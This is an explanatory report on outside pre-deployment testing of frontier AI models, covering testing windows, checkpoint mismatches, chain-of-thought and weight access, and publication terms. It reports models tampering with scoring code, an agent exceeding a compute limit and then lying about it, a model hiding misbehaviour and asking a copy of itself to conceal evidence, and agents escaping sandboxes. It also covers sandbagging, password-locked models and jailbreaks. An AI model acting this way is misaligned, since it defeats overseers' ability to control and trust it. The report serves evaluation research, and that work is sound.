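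Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how governments might do it. Anthropic had already said that working with METR took a lot of engineering support. Stein-Perlman could see why deep access might need that much support, but not why sharing an ordinary API connection would. A commenter who had apparently worked on METR's side said the work was difficult because Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while METR needed a steady connection, and because the contact people at both organisations kept changing. If so, much of the difficulty was temporary.

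The companies also complained that the terms were unclear. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had pressed the British institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks, according to a Financial Times report of early 2024 summarised in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. This seems the strongest of their complaints, because a company planning a launch needs both answers and neither Sunak's speech nor the Bletchley text gave either. But the companies could have helped to settle the terms, because the institute had no power to impose them.

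### What changed between May and August

At a second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the Bletchley statement, the commitments listed in writing what the companies themselves would do. The companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

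The Seoul text was much weaker on outside testing. It said companies should consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their "home governments". Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks. A signatory could therefore keep every promise without giving any outside tester access, as long as it disclosed that. For American companies, the reference to "home governments" again favoured the US government over the UK's.

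The first clear case of a government testing an American company's model before release came in June. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, it announced that it had given the model to UK AISI for a safety evaluation before deployment. The institute had finished its tests and shared the results with its American counterpart under the April partnership. Only about two months earlier, Clark had called such testing very difficult to implement. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how long the institute had, how deep its access went or what it found. An undated later article, CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta, as having shared frontier models with the British institute before deployment.

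On 29 August the US institute announced that it had signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the short description it published, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the deal and wrote that it was important for this testing to happen at the national level.

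The institute did not publish the memoranda with the announcement, so outsiders could not see how many days before a launch the access would begin, which checkpoint the institute would get, whether it could fine-tune the model or use a helpful-only version, or what made a new model "major". They also could not see who had to approve publication of the findings, or whether a company had to do anything after a bad result. The announcement established a route to early access, which the two governments used for joint tests later that year, but outsiders could not judge from it whether that access would be good enough.

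### What AISI said it needed

By October 2024, AISI had conducted "several" pre-deployment tests, more than the public could identify by name. Looking back on its first year that month, it said that good tests required a helpful-only version of each model alongside the release version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. Of these, the Gemini 1.5 Pro testers had only control over filters, and the Gemini 1.0 Ultra testers had none.

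AISI also wanted regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the company staff who had the most experience evaluating the model. They could explain how to draw out its abilities and which safeguards the company planned for the released product, and they could share internal results so that AISI could check its own.

The testing window had to be long enough for rigorous tests, checks on the results and a report to the developer before deployment. AISI did not name a minimum number of days, but its method needs time for successive rounds of testing. It begins with quick automated tests and moves on to manual work, expert red-teaming and sometimes studies with human participants only if the earlier results are worrying or surprising. If access opens a week before launch, a worrying result in the first round leaves no time for the second. AISI described this escalation as an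 ideal it was still working towards. It also thought that a more sophisticated approach would test models during training, when they first passed the state of the art, and again after release, when a developer added new tools or features.

AISI and the companies still had no shared standard for which abilities were too dangerous, or for what a developer should do when a model had them. The companies had asked early in the year what would happen if a test found risks, and in October they and AISI still had not agreed on an answer. AISI was also still working out how to tell a developer about findings related to national security.

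## Autumn 2024 to spring 2025: tests lasting days, on versions other than the released one

Between September 2024 and April 2025, external evaluators had access to several major OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. In early 2024, outsiders could not confirm that this had happened for most models. But evaluators typically had a week or two, which gave most of them time for roughly one of the successive rounds of testing that AISI wanted, and they often worked on a version that the company was still changing.

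### METR's tests of the o1 models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI launched o1-preview and o1-mini, models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. According to METR's report, as quoted by miclchen, METR received o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing both on 9 September. It had twelve days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview.

METR tested whether the models could carry out long tasks on their own and do AI research. It could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do, because the models reasoned and planned well, their scores rose substantially after METR made only small changes to its agent software, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

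METR calls such failures "spurious", meaning that they may come from the test set-up or a correctable habit of the model rather than a real limit on its ability. METR could therefore offer only a lower limit on the model's ability, while a company or government checking before launch whether a model is below some danger threshold needs an upper limit.

Ten days was not enough, even though METR already had its tasks and software, because it had built that software around models that worked differently. If evaluators need weeks to learn how to test each new kind of model, they may not discover that a model has crossed a threshold until after its public release.

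OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December. METR also tested an earlier checkpoint of that model, and its staff confirmed that they had evaluated neither the released o1 nor o1-pro. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists its report on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as published on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after o1's launch.

### The joint American and British tests

The agreements that the US institute signed in August 2024 led to two joint tests with its British counterpart that autumn. The institutes first tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. Anthropic confirmed the test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch and published them on 19 November.

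US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had access for "a limited period" but did not give the number of days. Their staff first ran the tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand to find faults that might be lowering the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and software environments, ran the full set, and wrote up the results, fixing a few more bugs in the tasks during the write-up.

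US AISI and UK AISI ran separate tests and compared the model with an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The table gives the main scores from their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
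| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% is the most that humans achieved) | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are tiny. In the American cybersecurity test, scores of 32.5% and 35% differ by one task out of 40. By the institutes' formula, the standard error on such a score is about 7 percentage points, mostly because different tasks could have given a different score.

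In the biology tests, the model working alone did significantly worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions. When US AISI gave it bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. US AISI was trying this method for the first time. An evaluator with time only for the questions without tools would have missed the stronger result. UK AISI also worked on biology but chose not to publish its findings.

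Both institutes could usually get past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. US AISI did so with publicly available jailbreaks.

The institutes warned that nobody should read the results as showing whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They expected users to find ways the testers had not found in their limited time to draw out more of the model's abilities and bypass its safeguards. They had also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to pay a human to do it, so a user willing to spend more might get better results. They planned more extensive tests after release, which their agreements allowed.

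The o1 test went less smoothly because the early version the institutes received had trouble calling its software tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adjusted their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and ran the full set of tests. Problems remained, so they returned to the practice tasks, reduced the faults further, and ran the full set again.

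On the same 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45% when it had ten attempts at each, against 35% for the best comparison model. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again. On single attempts, o1 averaged 35% against 30%. Specialists from the US institute, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

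In the British tests, o1 and the best comparison model each solved 46% of apprentice-level tasks. On easier tasks, rated for technical people without cybersecurity expertise, o1 solved 79% against 90% for the best comparison model. Formatting faults may well explain why o1 fell behind only on the easier tasks, although the difference could also be chance.

The institutes wrote that a version of o1 better optimised for using tools might do better on many of the tests, and that they were making no claims about other versions. The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one.

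### A week each for GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. According to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days. METR ran what the card calls "quick experiments", using agent software it had optimised for o1, and estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes.

OpenAI also gave METR a subset of its own test results and explained how to interpret them. METR's scores for the model, like OpenAI's, were between those of GPT-4o and o1, which made METR's findings more robust. METR thought checking a developer's internal results was a promising approach for outside testers. If testers have a week, this is probably a better use of the time than starting from nothing. But the company chooses which results to share, and reproducing a few of them does not check the rest.

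A short test mattered less for GPT-4.5 than it would have for a stronger model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. METR cautioned more generally that testing a model after training ends gives outsiders only limited assurance, and that robust assurance might require tests during development and tests for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately hides what it can do.

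Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month. METR wrote that it had done most of its work on the model "in a single week" (quoted by miclchen). It published its report on 4 April and later put the model's time horizon at 54 minutes.

### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) put METR's work at 15 days, while METR described it as "only three weeks". Both are probably right, because three calendar weeks contain 15 working days. OpenAI may instead have counted the days of access, while METR included time for analysis. If the 15 were calendar days, METR would have had only about 11 working days.

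METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini, higher than for any other public model and above its own projection from past trends. It also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts, which affected most tasks little but some a lot. In one task, which was to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments. One method was to alter the timing functions to record almost no running time. METR scored successful cheating as zero.

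METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. It saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in the model's outputs, but warned that outputs might not reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as writing that it had worked "in a relatively short time" with simple agent software and expected that more effort would bring out higher performance. METR added that testing capabilities before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

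METR was one of several outside testers. OpenAI gave early access to the US institute for cyber and biological tests and to the British one for cyber, chemical and biological, and autonomy tests, along with an early version of the safeguards. Apollo Research tested the models for deception, and Pattern Labs, a security company, tested their ability to attack networks and avoid detection. OpenAI wrote that it gave third-party assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but the METR results in the card are for earlier checkpoints.

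### What the extra days are for

Evaluators spend much of their time on work that doesn't show in the final score. The institutes ran the full set of o1 tests a second time, for example, to remove faults unrelated to the model's hacking ability. If their access had ended after the first run, they would have had to publish numbers they knew were distorted, or publish nothing.

It is hard to predict how much such repairs would help. When a commentator assumed that 70% of o1's failures in METR's test were spurious and so "super easy to fix", a METR researcher disagreed. METR defines "spurious" broadly, and in its experience with earlier models, a small effort fixed perhaps half of those failures. Even at that rate, a test that stops early can make a model look clearly weaker than it will be after a few weeks of ordinary use.

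Evaluators also need time to adapt their agent software to the model. METR saw o1-preview improve substantially after a few days of this work, and after the launch other developers built agent software that made the model even better at coding. The same METR researcher expected comparable gains for o1 in the months after its release. Deeper access than ordinary users have would partly make up for the limited testing time, but the researcher said that testers rarely get much of it, for practical and economic reasons.

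Comparing models fairly requires extra runs. METR ran o3 on both its updated task set and its original one, because its long-term trend was based on the original. It also retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated tasks. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader noted that o3 had been allowed up to 16 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt and Claude only 2 million, and asked whether this explained part of o3's lead. A METR staff member mostly doubted it, because earlier agents had stopped improving well before 2 million tokens. But he said the limit might be out of date and that a colleague was re-examining it. A longer test could have included that check before publication.

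After a test, someone has to read what the agents did. Automatic scoring would have recorded o3's tampering as excellent performance. In one of Apollo's tests, an agent had 100 computing credits, too few for its job, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, finished the work, and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. A scorer that only checked whether the job was done would have passed it. Evaluators can use language models to pick out suspicious transcripts, but people still need to confirm the models' findings.

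Rare behaviour needs the most time, and a made-up example shows why. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 200 runs of a task. The chance that a single run looks normal is 199/200, or 0.995, so the chance that *n* runs in a row all look normal is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once needs that figure to drop to 0.05:

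0.995^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) ≈ 598

So the evaluator needs about 600 runs. If each run takes 8 hours and the evaluator can keep 50 going at once, the 12 batches would take 96 hours, or four days without a break, before any analysis.

Four days would fit into the seven that METR had with GPT-4.5 only if the software worked from the first morning. If the evaluator found a fault on the third day, or the developer sent a new checkpoint, the four days would start again. With 24 runs instead of 600, the evaluator would have had only an 11% chance of seeing the behaviour even once.

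In 600 runs, the behaviour would turn up three times on average, which is too few to measure how common it is. If it never turned up, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that it happens in fewer than about 1 in 200 runs, but only for that task, set-up and checkpoint. Reading the transcripts at 15 minutes each would take one person 150 hours, or almost four working weeks.

A developer can cut the machine time to two days by giving testers enough capacity for 100 parallel runs. But people have to do the reading and the repairs, and a small nonprofit can't hire and train more of them in the week before a launch.

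### Why testers get a different version

After the main stage of training on huge amounts of text, companies keep training a model for weeks or months on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on when to refuse. This later work, called post-training, often continues until shortly before launch, so outside testers who waited for the final version would have almost no time with it. Companies therefore give them a checkpoint from partway through post-training and keep training the model while testing goes on. Earlier access gives testers more time, but the model can also change more after they start.

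For this reason, giving testers more time means giving them a version less like the released one, unless the company also leaves a gap between finishing the model and launching it. The same thing had happened with GPT-4 in 2023. Sometimes the company replaces the checkpoint during the test. Testers looking for problems in how o3 and o4-mini handled images received several near-final checkpoints from OpenAI over the course of their work. OpenAI reported the results together, so a reader cannot tell which version produced which answer.

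The mismatch between the tested and released versions matters more for some tests than for others. Post-training probably changes a model's factual knowledge of a subject like virology rather little, since most of that knowledge comes from pretraining. It can change agent skills a great deal, because models often learn to call tools in the right format during post-training. If OpenAI fixed o1's tool-calling problems before launch, the joint test probably understated the released model's agent skills.

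Tests of safeguards are the most sensitive to differences between the tested and released versions. The institutes could not test any safeguard that OpenAI had not yet added to their version of o1, and a jailbreak that works on one checkpoint may fail on the next. An early version can also look worse than the released product if outsiders find bad behaviour that the company then trains away, as Anthropic said happened with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

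The difference between the tested and released versions matters little for a model far below every danger threshold. But a model close to a threshold could cross it with a modest improvement in the last weeks of training, and the outside report would still describe it as below.

Even when the tested version matches the released one, the match doesn't last. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4.5 card that the model's performance in use might vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the system. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

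A quicker remedy is to repeat a small part of the test. Once evaluators have software that works with a checkpoint, they can run a sample of the tasks on the launch candidate in a day or two and see whether the scores have changed. OpenAI had given assessors the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini, so this was possible by spring 2025.

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, five days before o3's launch, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside groups had for safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* added that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless and said the company should now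 be more cautious. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

OpenAI told the newspaper that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, including by automating tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks.

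There is evidence for OpenAI's explanation. For GPT-4.5, the company ran automated tests of dangerous capabilities throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then ran a final set on the launched model. A few days of testing are more useful at the end of such a series than on their own. The final set also avoided the problem of testing a version other than the released one, unlike the seven months of expert testing on GPT-4.

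The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the cut in testing time, because the six months in the newspaper's account seem to be roughly the length of OpenAI's whole testing programme rather than of one evaluator's window.

But automation speeds up running tests much more than the rest of the work. It does little to shorten the days that METR and the two institutes spent finding out why a new model was failing. OpenAI described its own results for GPT-4.5 as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training or better agent software could bring out behaviour its tests had missed.

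Automated tests also tend to cover problems that people have already found. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused test sets from its earlier red-teaming of o3-mini and of deep research, its web-research agent, instead of having people attack the new model directly. These sets were still hard for its models, as OpenAI argued, and GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on only about half of each. But attacks written against o3-mini are unlikely to expose a weakness that only GPT-4.5 has.

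The reply is least convincing for outside evaluators, because OpenAI's automation speeds up OpenAI's tests, while METR and the government institutes use their own tasks and software and have to adapt them to each model. The published testing periods support the newspaper's basic point that outsiders had days, with six for o1-preview, twelve for o1-mini and seven for GPT-4.5. But the periods did not shrink steadily. METR had fifteen days with o3 and o4-mini, longer than any of those, and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer.

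OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing details that let readers check this. Its GPT-4.5 system card gives the length of METR's access, and its o3 system card gives the length of METR's work. The two governments said only that their own access to o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was limited.

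## 2025 to 2026: how far testers could see into models' reasoning and internals

With more time, evaluators can collect more outputs, but outputs alone leave them unsure why a model scored low. Earlier tests had shown that the cause can be inability, a refusal or a broken tool. The model may also be sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. A company that mistakes one of the other causes for inability will think its model safer than it is.

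Testers can often find refusals and broken tools by reading transcripts. Sandbagging is much harder to catch this way, because a model that did it well would give wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes. From 2025, some evaluators could look for it in the model's written reasoning. The companies were much slower to give them access to the model's internals.

### What each kind of access adds

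Casper and colleagues (2024) made the original case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A tester who can only send prompts covers a tiny part of what users could type, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the tester thinks of. Prompting is also an unreliable way to find hidden triggers, known as backdoors. A tester with the weights and gradients can search for failures systematically and retrain the model to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data and the developer's own test results.

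The chain of thought is probably the easiest of these to share, because the model already writes it as text. A tester, or another model acting as a monitor, searches it for signs that the model plans to cheat, hold back or mislead. In April 2026 OpenAI added measurements of how much this helps to its system card for o3. In 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments, a monitor model had to infer safety-relevant facts about another model's behaviour from only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. The score multiplies the share of problem cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

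OpenAI also tested whether o3 could follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. It succeeded only about 1% of the time on long stretches of reasoning, which suggests that o3 would have had trouble disguising its reasoning if it had tried. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but outsiders can now repeat some of them because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

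METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes independent experiments with similar results, in which models received clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. This is less reassuring for easy tasks, because a model needs little planning to deliberately pick the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

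Token probabilities can make a tester's estimates much more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly half the time. A tester who asks it 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, while one who can read the probabilities gets the figure from a single query. This works best for models that answer without reasoning first. A reasoning model's final probabilities apply only to the reasoning it wrote in that sample, so the tester still has to collect many samples. Probabilities also do little to help testers distinguish inability from sandbagging, because both can give the right answer a low probability.

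Fine-tuning tests more directly whether a model has an ability. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Clever prompting was enough for multiple-choice questions. In a code-writing test, only further training recovered the ability from the models that hid it best.

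In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked openly downloadable models from which researchers had tried to remove harmful knowledge. They used five methods that change only the input and six that change the weights or activations. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning undid the removal. The success of the tampering attacks also gave a cautious estimate of how well new prompt-based attacks would do. A tester with fine-tuning access might therefore estimate in a few days what many users could find by prompting over months.

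*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by UK AISI researchers and outside colleagues, tested whether sandbagging can be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably with prompts, internal signals or training. Prompt-based methods failed on models that imitated a weaker model well. Training on one correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for a launch decision, because the company mainly needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its first score.

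Activations could in principle give evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. Testers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise internal patterns that go with behaviours such as lying. They can also change the activations and see whether a hidden behaviour appears.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR saw very little of o3's reasoning in spring 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot in which METR wrote a classifier, a model prompted to rate how likely a piece of reasoning was to involve cheating. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3, then sent METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 picked at random from the rest. METR read them and confirmed that the classifier had found real reasoning about cheating, which closely resembled the explanations in o3's visible output.

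Ten random cases are too few to measure what the classifier missed. Even if all ten had been clean, as many as 26% of the remaining queries could have involved cheating, at 95% confidence (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). METR still thought the arrangement promising because it gave outsiders some assurance while keeping nearly all of the reasoning on OpenAI's servers, with little risk to the company's secrets.

METR could analyse the reasoning of GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several outside groups had direct access to the chain of thought, which let them look for sandbagging and scheming that might not show elsewhere. METR used AI models to review the reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming.

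METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for the model. It judged that further incremental development was unlikely to produce either AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or a model able to acquire and keep the resources to run without human control. It also assessed whether the model could sabotage work inside OpenAI.

These conclusions depended on facts METR could not get from the model, so it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's GPT-5 report omits some of the checklist's wording. The table below comes from METR's November 2025 evaluation of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which also relied on METR's own results, the model's reasoning and OpenAI's statements.

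| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not pushed the model to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | The measured abilities fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume |
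| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI's evidence, safety work or security | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and gave it no security-critical role without some human oversight |
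| METR's ceiling of 20 hours for time horizons over the next six months was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about METR's assumptions |

METR did not independently verify any of these statements and assumed they were true. It did gather some related evidence. For instance, it ran Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex software, and in preliminary results the model did much worse there than with METR's usual software, which fits OpenAI's statement that METR was not missing a powerful tool. But an evaluator cannot learn through an API what the training rewarded or what jobs the model does inside the company.

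OpenAI's statement about training matters most because METR looked for sandbagging in the model's reasoning, and finding none would prove little if OpenAI had trained against the chain of thought. METR could check the outputs against the reasoning, but it relied heavily on OpenAI's word to judge whether the reasoning was reliable. It thought Codex-Max was unlikely to be able or inclined to mislead it significantly without leaving evidence, but added that "our evidence is weak".

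With this wording, OpenAI could truthfully say that it knew of no contradicting evidence even if nobody at the company had looked for any. Charnock and colleagues classify yes-or-no statements about a company's test results as minimal disclosure. Full internal reports, with methods, thresholds and transcripts, would let an evaluator see what the company had tested.

### Who approves the text

OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before publication, and the cuts Sato listed included specific language from the assurance checklist. This made it hard for readers to judge how firm OpenAI's answers were, even though METR had relied on them.

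In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased model versions, explicitly including "snapshots", as confidential. Testers often work on an earlier checkpoint that never becomes public, so under these terms they would still need permission to publish those results after the launch. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

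OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check can help both sides, but it also gives the company a chance to dispute findings it dislikes. METR got better terms for a pilot assessment of several companies in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, though it said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

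### Reviewing the company's own evidence

Outside evaluators can also review a developer's experiments and arguments instead of testing the model. OpenAI used this approach before it released gpt-oss-120b. Anyone can download that model's weights and train it further, so OpenAI first did this itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method because, it said, few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure to run such experiments.

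METR and other reviewers received a detailed description of the training data, transcripts from a trial on o4-mini, and an early draft of OpenAI's paper. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations. One of the urgent ones was to report refusal rates before and after the training, so that readers could tell whether the model had refused a task or was unable to do it. OpenAI responded with results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

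According to OpenAI's model card, the company adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR counted 8, including five of the six urgent ones. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, a request for clear criteria for when a model's capability counts as "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI first described its judgement as holistic, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR could improve the measurements, but it therefore did not know what result would have worried the company. OpenAI also had METR remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential.

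In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with two reviews, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR. The report assessed the risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on documents and arguments about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR ran no new tests of the models. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials, so METR could judge whether the redactions hid anything important from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment, but it had to take many of the company's answers on good faith, and it warned that the process would not withstand a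 developer who tried to game it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, received a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also had at least some evidence of its own, from time horizons it had already measured for several Claude models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report. It published both its original review and an update, with an appendix on the differences.

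Reviewing a company's documents can show testers things they cannot learn by prompting a model, such as how the company monitors its own use of it. The reviewers' conclusions then depend on the quality of those documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

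### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

METR could also read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Sol cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it partly reassuring that it and OpenAI had caught these fairly open faults, because it thought they would probably also notice more serious ones, such as systematic power-seeking. It credited OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its willingness to share incidents.

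This reassurance is limited, because catching clumsy concealment shows only that the monitoring works on clumsy concealment, and nobody can count the cases it missed. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. METR therefore wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It considered this impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, since validation requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

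In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If so, a tester who gets the same access to Astra that METR had to Sol will learn less from it. Access to raw reasoning was the main thing outside testers gained in 2025, but it is useful only while models reason in text that people or monitors can follow. GPT-5's reasoning already contained some non-standard language.

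Access to activations might make up for some of this loss, but outside evaluators had apparently not piloted white-box methods on any closed frontier model by January 2026. Charnock and colleagues used research on open models to describe the more innovative methods, and considered white-box access beyond the current state of the art.

Little had changed in ordinary outside tests by the summer. METR's list of the access it received for Sol includes no token probabilities, activations or fine-tuning. The unusually deep access that OpenAI described giving UK AISI for safeguard tests included the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor models, but not activations or weights. The main exception is interpretability work, the study of a model's internal computations, which is part of the arrangements for evaluators inside OpenAI from July 2026.

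### Why developers limit access

There is evidence for the companies' main worry, that deeper access would help someone copy the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) used the data that OpenAI's public API returned with each answer to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They also worked out the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret, but they did not come close to copying a whole model.

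In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped the dangers of such access for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. Besides theft, they listed rebuilding a model's abilities elsewhere, manipulating it, bypassing its safeguards, exposing material by accident, stealing an evaluator's login, and keeping access after a test has ended. They rated each danger for six types of access, from ordinary queries to the computing infrastructure. They also described a self-sustaining problem in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, and evaluators then lack the information to do useful work.

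Evaluators can also cause harm without stealing anything. They may learn ways around a safeguard that would help an attacker if leaked, and someone who assesses several companies could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

A newer worry is that models may escape the tester's environment. In 2026 OpenAI reported that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, had misconfigured an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, which let the models get online. This is a good reason to demand better containment from testers, but a weaker reason to prefer in-house testing, because OpenAI's own agents had broken out of an evaluation and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

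Staff time is another obstacle, because someone at the company has to build the special interface, vet the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the weeks before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison for each evaluation, and standard terms so that the two sides don't negotiate every contract from scratch.

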